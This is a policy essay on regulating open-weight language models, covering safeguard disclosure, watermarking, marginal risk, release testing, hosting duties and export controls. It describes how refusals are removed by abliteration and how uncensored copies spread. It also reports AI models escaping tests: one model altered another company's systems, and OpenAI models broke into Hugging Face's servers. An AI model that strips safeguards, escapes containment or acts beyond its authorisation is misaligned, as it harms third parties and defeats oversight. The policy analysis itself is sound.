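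Whether defaults reduce harm overall depends on how misusers behave. A rough formula shows what has to be true:

harm avoided = s × r × (1 − d)

Suppose 60% of the harm comes from people who would use the model as released, and a better default would block half of that harm. If 20% of the blocked harm happens anyway because people get what they want elsewhere, the default prevents 24% of the total harm. If 90% of the blocked harm happens anyway, the default prevents only 3%.

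Most users plausibly never modify a model, but s measures harm, not users. If 95 of every 100 users leave the model unmodified and the other five run fraud businesses, s could be close to zero. The *Malla* study suggests that many misusers do use whatever is readily available. Malicious projects on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, against 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. But those users were using a vendor's product, and the vendor had already worked around the model's defaults.

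Refusals do hinder malicious use. Even in projects built for malicious purposes, 48% of the responses to requests for phishing sites on FlowGPT and 55% on Poe were refusals on ethical grounds. These projects ran almost entirely on closed models. The open models that Mishra and colleagues tested for phishing often helped without any tampering, so r would be low unless developers improved the models they release.

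Sokhansanj ran a small test with two prompts. Four unmodified models on his laptop all wrote a false post about a change to the US election date, some with a warning, and all refused to urge violent revolution in China. A copy of Qwen3-8B, one of the four, that someone had altered to remove its refusals complied with both requests and included instructions for attacks. The default refusals made a large difference for the China prompt and almost none for the election prompt. Sokhansanj infers that running a model locally changes how it behaves, but he did not run the same model both locally and in the cloud, so the difference may come from the models themselves.

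The biggest problem for the argument is that someone who wants to misuse a model does not need to modify it if someone else has already done so and uploaded the result. One common method, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's internal activations that produces refusals and removes it without further training. Once one person has done this, others can download the altered copy as easily as the original. According to Lin and colleagues in 2025, Hugging Face acts against such models only when users report them.

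Default safeguards can prevent much harm only if a good deal of it comes from people who act on impulse, give up when a model refuses, and do not know or care that they could find an uncensored copy with one search. Someone who wants to harass a former partner late at night might fit that description. A phishing business fits it poorly, because it needs to search only once and can then send thousands of emails. Defaults do help a company building a customer-service bot, since it has no reason to look for an uncensored model.

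Even where this argument holds, it supports requiring developers to include safeguards, whereas the baseline's disclosure duty lets them include none as long as they say so. The argument also doesn't support an opt-in tracing tool, since such a tool is not a default.

### Telling deployers what is missing

Disclosure takes little effort because a developer can say in a paragraph whether it published a safety filter with the weights. Deployers then know whether to add one.

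The Center for American Progress wants developers to give deployers comprehensive safety documentation, because deployers otherwise have to piece the rules together from help forums, technical pages and legal policies. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities can go unmet when many companies handle a model, and that poor documentation makes this worse. According to Sokhansanj, this happens because each company assumes that another one, earlier or later in the chain, has dealt with safety. Documentation stating "refusal training only, no input or output filter" would make that assumption harder to defend.

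The 2025 study of uncensored models shows why the lack of such a line matters. Hugging Face had about 700,000 models in June 2024, and the researchers estimated that each would take ten minutes or more to install. Installing them all one after another would take about 13 years, before any testing. The team had to infer which models lacked safeguards from records of the models and data each was built from. One model, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, came with no information on its safeguards, but its page listed a training dataset known for harmful content. In the team's tests, the model answered 93% of harmful requests.

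A disclosure duty would help most with honest developers who document their models only briefly. People who strip out safeguards have less reason to obey it, although some already advertise the removal in the model's name to attract users, as with WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and Daredevil-8B-abliterated. This does not settle whether deployers would act on a disclosure.

### Showing what a system did not write

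Supporters of an optional tracing tool can argue that honest deployers would want it. Suppose a small company uses an open-weight model to answer customers, and someone accuses it of sending a phishing email. If the company watermarks everything its system writes, it can run the detector on the email. A missing mark is evidence that the text came from elsewhere.

Sokhansanj comes close to this argument when he proposes voluntary schemes for establishing and verifying authorship, with journalists, researchers and software developers setting their own practices. He is thinking of people who want to prove what they wrote, which is easier than proving that a system did not write something.

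Suppose the detector finds 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. It is then about 20 times as likely to find no mark in an email from elsewhere as in one from the company. If rewording the email cuts the detection rate to 50%, that ratio falls to about two, which would not persuade many people. These figures are invented, and real detection rates vary widely.

The company also needs its own key. If every deployer uses the key that came with the model, the watermark identifies only the model, and a phishing email from another user of the same model would test positive. An accuser could also claim that the company had switched the watermark off for that one message, which is easy to do when the company runs the model itself. A generation log kept by an outside party would rebut that claim better, but it would cost more and expose customers' text to that party. The benefit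 to honest deployers is modest and depends on their keeping the watermark on all the time.

### The proposals that come closest

Partnership on AI's guidance comes closest to a full division of duties. It spreads 15 measures across model providers (its term for developers), "adapters" who modify models, hosting services and app developers. Model providers would publish safety guidance and tools, embed watermarks, and release models with a digital fingerprint that helps others trace them. Adapters would try to preserve the original safeguards. Hosting services would moderate what they distribute and monitor the models they run, and app developers would add filters for their own uses.

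None of this is compulsory. The guidance records what workshop participants thought sensible, along with the weaknesses of each measure. It describes watermarks in a language model's weights as technically infeasible and finds no robust method for marking text from open or closed models. Researchers have since trained marks into weights, including the conditional tag for phishing emails, so the judgement about weights is out of date, at least in the laboratory.

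Under PRISM, a design by Neumann and Jones, developers would ship every open model with two small, separate filter models, one to check the prompt and one to check the output. Each filter estimates the probability that a text is unsafe and removes the text if that probability exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold means stricter filtering. The developer picks the pair of filters that needs the least compute while keeping the whole system above a chosen standard of usefulness. Because the filters are separate, retraining the main model leaves them intact. This also matters for companies with no harmful intent, since Neumann and Jones cite research in which as few as ten harmless training examples damaged a model's built-in safeguards.

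Users can run the main model without the filters, and Neumann and Jones suggest using the licence to prevent this. Software would check online whether a user's filters were up to date, and if they were not, the licence would lapse and the model would stop working. The requirement would be binding by contract rather than by law. Neumann and Jones do not explain how a lapsed licence would stop weights already on someone's disk, and an online check would not suit people who chose a local model so they could work offline. They also acknowledge that nobody has built or tested the system.

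Sokhansanj proposes combining content provenance, meaning records or marks that show where a text came from, with legal protection for people who take precautions. He opposes mandatory traceability because it would destroy the privacy and independence that make local models worth having. Open-source communities would instead write the provenance standards and enforce them through peer review, reputation and moderation. Developers who document their models, guard against jailbreaks and meet community standards would qualify for a "safe harbour", which is protection from liability for harms they could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Deployers could qualify for one by following the developer's safety guidelines.

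Sokhansanj borrows the idea of a liability shield from cybersecurity, where an Ohio law protects companies with reasonable security controls from some lawsuits over data breaches. Like Ball's certification scheme, the shield gives developers a reason to volunteer. But it only motivates those who face a real threat of being sued, such as identifiable companies. Sokhansanj himself considers liability almost impossible to enforce against people who run models out of sight, so the shield gives them little reason to volunteer.

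## The case against binding open developers

Supporters of the baseline worry that a fraudster refused by a closed service will download an open model instead. Opponents ask how much the open model adds to the harm he could do anyway. Their best-developed arguments come from researchers, many at Princeton and Stanford, who were mostly considering licensing, liability and outright bans, so some of their objections apply to only part of this baseline.

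### Marginal risk, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the harm open models add beyond that from closed models and older tools such as web search. It sets out six steps for assessing this risk, based on how computer-security teams analyse threats.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here the attacker is a fraudster with little skill who wants staff to log in on a fake page. The analyst then considers the risk that exists without open models. Phishing was common before chatbots, and a fraudster can copy a real notice from a personnel department. Third, the analyst considers existing defences, such as mail filters, which can catch a suspicious message whether a person or a model wrote it.

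The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make things worse. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that closed models can also write targeted phishing emails, and that these emails are dangerous because of the malware they carry. Later evidence supports the first point. Chatbots helped the Reuters reporters write phishing emails, and nearly all the malicious services in the *Malla* study ran on closed models. The second point doesn't fit the email in this example, which carries no malware and relies on its wording to persuade the reader.

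The analyst then considers how easily defenders could respond. A mail provider can use language models to spot phishing, and an employer can require a second login step so that a stolen password is not enough. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. The main one here is that writing emails was never what held fraudsters back. That is plausible for one email in English, but less so for a gang that wants a model to hold thousands of personal conversations in languages its members do not speak.

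On this analysis, one phishing email from an open model adds very little risk. Whole campaigns might add more, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, though they stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The phishing study, by Hazell (2023), described the threat clearly but did not show that open models could get past email services' defences.

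The framework does not always support the case for open models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake intimate images, they found considerable marginal risk, because people can retrain open image models to depict a particular person and have already done so.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, asked a DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online fraud, including romance scams. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the model complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This shows how much depends on the developer's choices about refusal. It does not establish marginal risk, because a fraudster refused by the American models might have jailbroken them or used something else.

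### Where the marginal-risk argument is weak

The marginal risk argument is weaker against a rule for everyone than against a rule for open models alone. Suppose a fraudster can use either of two models and will switch if one refuses. Making only one of them refuse would not stop him, but making both refuse might. Each model therefore seems harmless only while the other is available. The baseline is meant to cover both, though it cannot change models that people have already downloaded.

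The comparison also shifts over time, because each newly public model becomes one of the existing tools against which analysts judge the next release. Ten releases could therefore add a lot of risk in total, even if each adds only a little.

Kapoor and colleagues expected their framework's answers to change as models improved, but they do not appear to have revised it since February 2024. They acknowledged from the start that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen risks. Their low rating for the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws now looks shakier, because it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put the open-weight model Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier, which would leave defenders with a smaller lead.

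Critics have mostly proposed alternatives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those that have passed a rigorous risk assessment. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of significant marginal risk before governments restrict open models, whereas a tiered system requires developers to demonstrate safety before release. This dispute matters less for a duty to publish a paragraph about safety filters, because a requirement that is easy to meet needs less evidence to justify it.

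### How a tracing duty can become a ban

*Considerations for governing open foundation models*, which Bommasani's group published in *Science* in October 2024, makes the related argument that rules which never mention open models may still affect them more than closed ones. AcaWiki's summary of the article gives three examples: liability for what users generate, duties to disclose training data, and guarantees that people can trace a model's output. Rules on tracing often assume that the developer still controls the model.

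If a law required developers to ensure that their models' output stays traceable, a closed service could comply because it runs the model itself. An open-weight developer could add a watermark, but once a user removed it, the developer would be breaking the law and unable to fix the violation. Developers could be sure of complying only if they never published the weights.

Kapoor and colleagues say open developers would find watermarking rules difficult to meet if regulators applied them strictly, regardless of how others adapt or use the model. Some of the same researchers make a stronger claim in AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, where they say that requiring provenance and making open developers liable for later harm would amount to a "de facto ban". Whether a duty works as a ban therefore depends on its wording.

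| What the law requires | What the developer has to control | Can it still publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| All output, including from modified copies, stays traceable | Everything users do, indefinitely | No |
| All output carries a watermark | The code each user runs, unless the weights produce the mark | Only with an in-weight watermark that users cannot remove |
| The release includes a tracing tool and instructions | Its own files | Yes |
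| The model passes a stated tracing test at release | Its own files and the test | Yes, if some method can pass |
| Nobody may remove a mark in order to deceive | Nothing, since the duty falls on whoever removes it | Yes |

The safest wording limits the duty to what the developer releases and excludes responsibility for changes other people make. Parts of this already exist in law. The EU requires marking only as far as technically feasible, and China forbids people to remove labels maliciously. Even a test at release can become a ban if legislators demand a watermark that survives retraining, because no known method produces one.

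Opponents are right that requiring developers to guarantee traceability would stop people publishing weights, but rules worded to avoid this would mainly catch people who leave the tracing mark in place.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, replies that developers should not omit safeguards just because users can remove them. Users can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by further training where the company allows it. This is a good reason to require safeguards at release, but not to make open developers guarantee that they last, because only a closed service can close the account of a user it catches tampering.

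Lawmakers could instead place duties on the people who modify models, many of whom are hobbyists. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that this group is large and diverse, which makes direct rules hard to apply.

### The same duty for a volunteer and a company

Bommasani and colleagues describe "asymmetric compliance burdens," where the same rule is harder for open developers to comply with than for closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* attributes this to closed developers' control over who uses their models, which makes it easier for them to comply with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules.

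A fixed compliance cost would also burden small developers more than large ones. There seems to be no published estimate of what the two duties would cost, and Bommasani and colleagues give no figure for compliance in general. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50,000 per release, it would add less than 1% to Meta's computing bill for its Llama 2 models, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would have been around $6 million at early 2024 prices. The same $50,000 would be ten times the computing bill of a university group that spent $5,000 retraining an existing model, and a hundred times that of a volunteer who spent $500.

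The disclosure duty would be far less of a burden. A volunteer could write "refusal training only, no filter" in a minute, if the law accepts a statement that short. But the work would add up if everyone who uploads a retrained model had to write a longer document. An hour of paperwork for each of the roughly 700,000 models on Hugging Face in mid-2024 would total about 350 working years.

Tracing content takes more work than disclosing safety filters. Someone has to choose a method, test it, keep the detection key secret and answer investigators' requests, perhaps for years. A company can assign staff to this, but by the time the first request arrives, a student may have graduated and a volunteer project may have disbanded.

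Exempting small developers or weaker models, the usual answer, would reopen the gap the baseline is meant to close, because even a weak model can write a phishing email. California's marking law has an exemption of this kind and applies only above a million monthly users. A public body could instead provide a free marking tool and run the detector, which would take most of the burden off volunteers without exempting anyone.

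On disclosure, opponents of binding open developers are closer to supporters than their argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that open developers say which safety practices they have applied and which they leave to deployers. They propose this as good practice, not law, but it is almost the same as what a disclosure mandate would require. In a 2023 transparency index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major open developers scored on average 20 percentage points higher than closed ones. The index covers much more than safety filters, so it is evidence of general openness, not of compliance with this duty.

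AcaWiki's summary of the *Science* article recommends designing disclosure rules so that they do not discourage developers from publishing data or documentation. A rule would discourage publication if it penalised errors in a published document more heavily than publishing nothing.

### Openness as a safety measure

Some opponents go further and argue that publishing weights makes AI safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who took part concluded that open weights, shared safety tools and public governance let outsiders examine models and communities adapt safeguards to their own languages and cultures.

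Open weights have some specific benefits. Certain standard scores for how well a model detects harmful content require the probability the model assigned to each answer. François and colleagues say some closed services do not provide these probabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate the scores. A deployer with its own copy of a model also avoids surprise updates that change how the model behaves. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research needs models without filters, such as work by Park and colleagues that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech. A rule requiring filters could hinder this research, while a rule requiring disclosure would not.

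The San Francisco group describes safety as at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. That supports placing duties on deployers. It also supports disclosure, because François and colleagues note that most closed models sold through APIs have some built-in protection, while people building on open models must assemble their own from tools that often do not work together. The group does not oppose regulation in general and accepts that rules can help enforce standards.

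The proceedings record what participants agreed on and do not measure whether openness reduces harm. People from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models, helped write them, as did people from independent research groups.

Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* objects to comparing open-weight models with open-source software. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, its users can install the repaired version, and most want to. When researchers find that a model will write phishing emails, the developer can publish a better one, but a fraudster will keep the old file. He can also learn how to break a safeguard from a paper explaining how it fails. Openness probably does help people find problems, but it does much less to fix them in copies held by people who want to misuse the model.

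### The letter of July 2026

The industry made its case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July that appeared as Washington was debating how to respond to strong Chinese models. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the letter as an effort to prevent restrictions. The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, the use of one model's output to train another, but accept that governments may act against unlawful copying.

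The letter does not mention watermarks or the disclosure of safety filters. It does concede the point behind the tracing duty, saying of released weights that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, and argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Everything they ask for would be compatible with a disclosure duty but not with a guarantee of traceability.

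Twenty-five organisations signed the joint letter on the first day, and *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. By 27 July OpenAI and Google had signed, leaving Anthropic as the only major AI developer that had not, according to *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り* (Raymond, 2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026).

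Many signatories have money at stake. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run and plans to spend $26 billion on developing such models over five years. 吕 also attributes OpenAI's absence to its need to protect its income from closed models. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, so commercial interest did not reliably predict who would sign. Ollama and LM Studio, whose software lets people run downloaded models on their own computers, also signed. They might have to mark text under EU law.

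Dario Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic (2026). He denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

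Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. This baseline would cover those weaker models, so he is not asking for it either. The companies' public quarrel was about frontier models and China, and neither side proposed a rule for small open models that can already write good phishing emails.

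### Sovereignty

Governments outside the United States and China have another reason to resist limits on open weights. A foreign company can raise the price of a closed model that a country's hospitals use, or cut off their access to it, but it cannot switch off a model they have already downloaded.

Many national AI projects depend on open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects, counts 50 language-model efforts among 139 projects. Forty disclose how they built their model, and 23 of those used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* names Singapore's Sea-Lion, which its makers built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, whose configuration files showed that it was based on DeepSeek V3. If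 a European or American tracing rule led developers to stop publishing weights, projects like these would lose the models they build on.

However, open weights offer less independence than this suggests. Sharma argues that Chinese companies create a new dependence by giving the weights away and selling the services around them. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europe against replacing its reliance on American companies with reliance on Chinese ones.

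Beijing may also restrict the supply of open models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on the core technology of some advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the thresholds include a size of two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises easier licensing for other open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) describes a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. Although the rules are not final, companies must already register covered exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

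A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it, but it cannot count on getting the next one. Governments therefore have a reason to avoid rules that discourage publication, including any requirement to guarantee tracing, which nobody can do. This is a much weaker reason to oppose disclosure, which national projects need as much as anyone. Sea-Lion's team would count as a developer under the baseline, and it could not just repeat Alibaba's statement about Qwen, because its retraining of Qwen might have weakened the model's refusals.

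## The case for regulating release, hosting or use instead

Some critics of a universal baseline want stricter rules that bind fewer people. One group would test the most capable models before release and keep the weights private if the risk is too high, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Another would leave most developers alone and put duties on companies that host models or sell products built on them, and on people who use models to do harm. Regulators can usually find and fine a company, but they can't detect someone running a model on a laptop.

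### Testing before release

In June 2026, as the White House set up its voluntary testing programme, Dario Amodei called for compulsory rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wanted independent auditors to have an effective veto.

His July statement, which Anthropic published, explains why he would not simply ban open-weight models. He fears that an authoritarian government will build AI stronger than America's, but argues that open weights hardly matter to that risk, since the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its own army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He accepts that open weights may add to that risk, but argues that a ban on American companies using such models would miss the attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

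He would instead combine his mandatory tests with measures to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. The test results would show whether an open model adds risk. The chip and distillation measures would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

OpenAI asked Congress for something similar in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists its requests, including independent assessment and mandatory tests of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before deployment. OpenAI also wants compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Only whoever runs a model can monitor it and report such incidents, so imposing these duties on open developers would in effect ban open release, as would requiring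 them to guarantee traceability.

Writing in Tech Policy Press in August, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the most direct proposal. He wants Congress to make the federal review permanent and compulsory, apply it to open-weight models, and ban any model that fails. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems after an outside tester's mistake let it reach the internet during a security test. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from the tests version 1.1 went through. He is right about this case, since publishing the weights would do nothing to stop a model misbehaving on its own.

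Tests for deliberate misuse are harder to design. If evaluators only check whether a model, as released, refuses dangerous requests and resists attacks, a model with good learned refusals will pass, and somebody will then remove them. MacCarthy reports that a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer may have been wrong or no better than a textbook. To find out, evaluators would have to strip the refusals and measure what the model can do without them.

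Evaluators who find a dangerous capability have options between approving and forbidding publication. A Just Security essay against export controls on open models suggests matching each model's mode of release to its risk. For example, a developer could offer a risky model only through an API and publish the weights of a weaker one.

Withholding weights altogether is a severe step, and *Responsibility follows control* supports it only where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. It also requires extraordinary evidence. But the best evidence that a model is dangerous would come from people misusing it, and by then it is too late to withhold the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for shared standards for when openness is justified and when developers should hold back, so that each developer does not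 have to decide alone.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Regulators can get some of that evidence from closed models, which usually reach a new capability first. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

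If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, its developer can use the months before people can download a comparable model to watch how customers misuse it, and defenders can use them to start repairs. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shorter gap between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

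Other estimates are similar. An earlier AISI trends report, which used outside data, put the general gap at four to eight months. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites CAISI evaluations that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 level with a US model about six months older.

A gap measured in months can mean a large difference in ability if the best closed models improve suddenly. The gap also depends heavily on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of the leading American models. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI jointly tested its ability to turn known Chrome flaws into working attacks. It still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from doing the task.

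A gate therefore needs regular testing of both kinds of model, since a decision based on last year's gap could be badly wrong. It also delays a capability for long only if it covers nearly every developer who could publish it. If a regulator holds back an American model and a Chinese developer releases an equal one five months later, the gate has delayed the capability by five months. That may be enough time to repair software, but not to develop a vaccine.

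None of this applies to phishing, because small models can write phishing emails, and a capability-based gate would let those models through or never test them.

### An offer to the big laboratories

Most proposals for a gate on release would compel laboratories to comply, but the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* offers them a trade. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The think tank would grant this protection to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with each model passing an independent risk evaluation before release.

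The purpose is to get more open models released. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The think tank attributes this partly to American releases being voluntary and irregular, and so hard to plan around. Better American open models would also give honest companies a safer choice, given how readily DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but fraudsters would still choose whichever model helped them.

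The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. Each has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without giving away a company's trade secrets. The release schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators, because a laboratory that risked losing its antitrust protection by missing a release would have a reason to dispute a bad result. The evaluators would therefore need to be independent of the laboratories in both funding and staff.

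Because the arrangement is optional, a laboratory that does not want the protection could publish a model without evaluation. The arrangement would work better alongside a compulsory test than in place of one.

### What a host can do

The second group holds that each rule should bind the party that controls the relevant decision, a principle *Responsibility follows control* states for AI in general. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* puts the principle more briefly as "conduct, not code", and argues that regulators and prosecutors should pursue harmful behaviour and leave the technology alone.

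Hosting platforms control two different things, and a law would need separate duties for them.

A site that hosts model files can refuse a model, remove it later, or make people open an account and accept terms before they download it. It can also record who downloaded what. It could run a few hundred harmful prompts through each upload and flag models that answer nearly all of them, which would catch many uncensored copies that nobody reports. It can easily block an exact copy of a file it has removed, but a tiny change to the weights makes the file look new.

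Hosting sites carry so many models that checking them is difficult. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen alone. Many will be harmless adaptations for a particular language or trade, and a site that removed every model with a bad score would remove research models too.

The hosting site has no record of what a user does with a model after downloading it, including whether he alters it, passes it on or writes a single email with it. A download record might help police confirm a suspicion about someone they have already identified, but it would be of little use for finding him among millions of other users.

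**A service that runs models for customers** sees much more, and can screen prompts and log outputs much as a closed service can. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) tells companies that such services may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls, so some of what a law would require already exists for paying customers. The guide also warns that using an outside host raises data privacy questions. A compulsory log would make these more pressing, since it would cover every honest customer's text.

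Even this kind of host can miss the fraudster. A request for a polite notice from a personnel department looks like office work, and he can add the fake link himself. If he uses an app built on the service, the host may see only the app company's account. A duty to log would then have to cover the app company too and include some way to match its records to the host's.

Competition between hosts is another difficulty. Because the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the same model, and the Manhattan Institute notes that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Hosts with thin margins have little reason to pay for screening that their rivals skip, and a fraudster whose account one host closes can rent the same model from another. A host that screens alone therefore mostly protects its own reputation, and logging and customer checks have to be compulsory for all hosts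 in a market to do much good.

Strict filters also stop legitimate users. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers through software flaws that nobody had yet fixed. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, so it finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A law that made every host refuse such requests would have left private copies as the only option. Hosts could reduce this problem by giving verified security teams wider access, which is another reason for them to know their customers.

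### Which developers and users a government can reach

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM, Kimi K3, DeepSeek and Qwen. A pre-release requirement set in Washington or Brussels cannot be enforced directly against their developers.

The US government has more control over a closed American model than over an open-weight Chinese one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic turned the models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Another Lawfare article calls this the first US export control on an AI model rather than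 on the chips used to train it. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders.

Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The order had come in an unpublished letter, and lawyers still disagree about its legal basis. One question, raised on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. This is less of a question for open weights, because publishing them sends the whole model abroad. But an export licence requirement can stop only developers that have not yet published their weights and that the licensing government can punish.

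Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication. An export licence required then works much like a release gate, because putting a file on a public website makes it available in every country at once.

In the United States such a licence could also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Licensing systems that affect speech usually need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, which an unpublished letter is poorly suited to provide.

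In Washington, the discussion of Chinese models turned to bans. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on what the ban covers. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a version improved by an American start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

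Just Security lists a declaration of national emergency and a ban on government use among the measures that officials and commentators have proposed. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected Washington to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export without a licence.

| Measure | Who would have to obey | What it would miss |
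|---|---|---|
| Emergency order against commercial dealings in Chinese models | American companies that buy or sell access | Free downloads, unless the order also covers them |
| Ban on use in government systems | Agencies and their suppliers | All private use |
| Adding a developer to the Entity List | American firms that supply the developer | People using weights it has already published |
| Ban on hosting models that fail a safety test | Hugging Face and American cloud companies | Foreign hosts and existing copies |
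| Export licence before publication | American developers | Foreign developers |

None of these measures would stop the fraudster who already has a model on his laptop. MacCarthy thinks critics make too much of this kind of objection. He argues that gun bans and laws against child sexual abuse material can't be fully enforced either, but governments keep them because they make the banned things harder to get. Someone who wants a dangerous model needs either a site like Hugging Face to download it from or a cloud company to run it, and the United States can regulate both. After a ban, the models would be available only through illegal channels, and ordinary companies would not use them.

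How well a duty on cloud companies would work depends on the model's size. If each weight takes up four bits, a common compression for home use, an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A two-trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes and a cluster of expensive machines, so most people who want to use it will have to rent. The duty would therefore cover much of the use of the largest models but little of the use of small ones. That suits people worried about cyberattacks and pandemics, who are mostly concerned with the largest models, but it would help much less against fraud.

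The Chinese government is better placed than the American one to control Chinese releases, and its draft export rules would let it do so. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that, besides the size threshold of two trillion parameters, the rules cover models trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier law, and models in the world's top ten on certain rankings. The rules would not cover access through an API. But The Straits Times reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, so the draft could affect foreign hosts that want the newest Chinese models.

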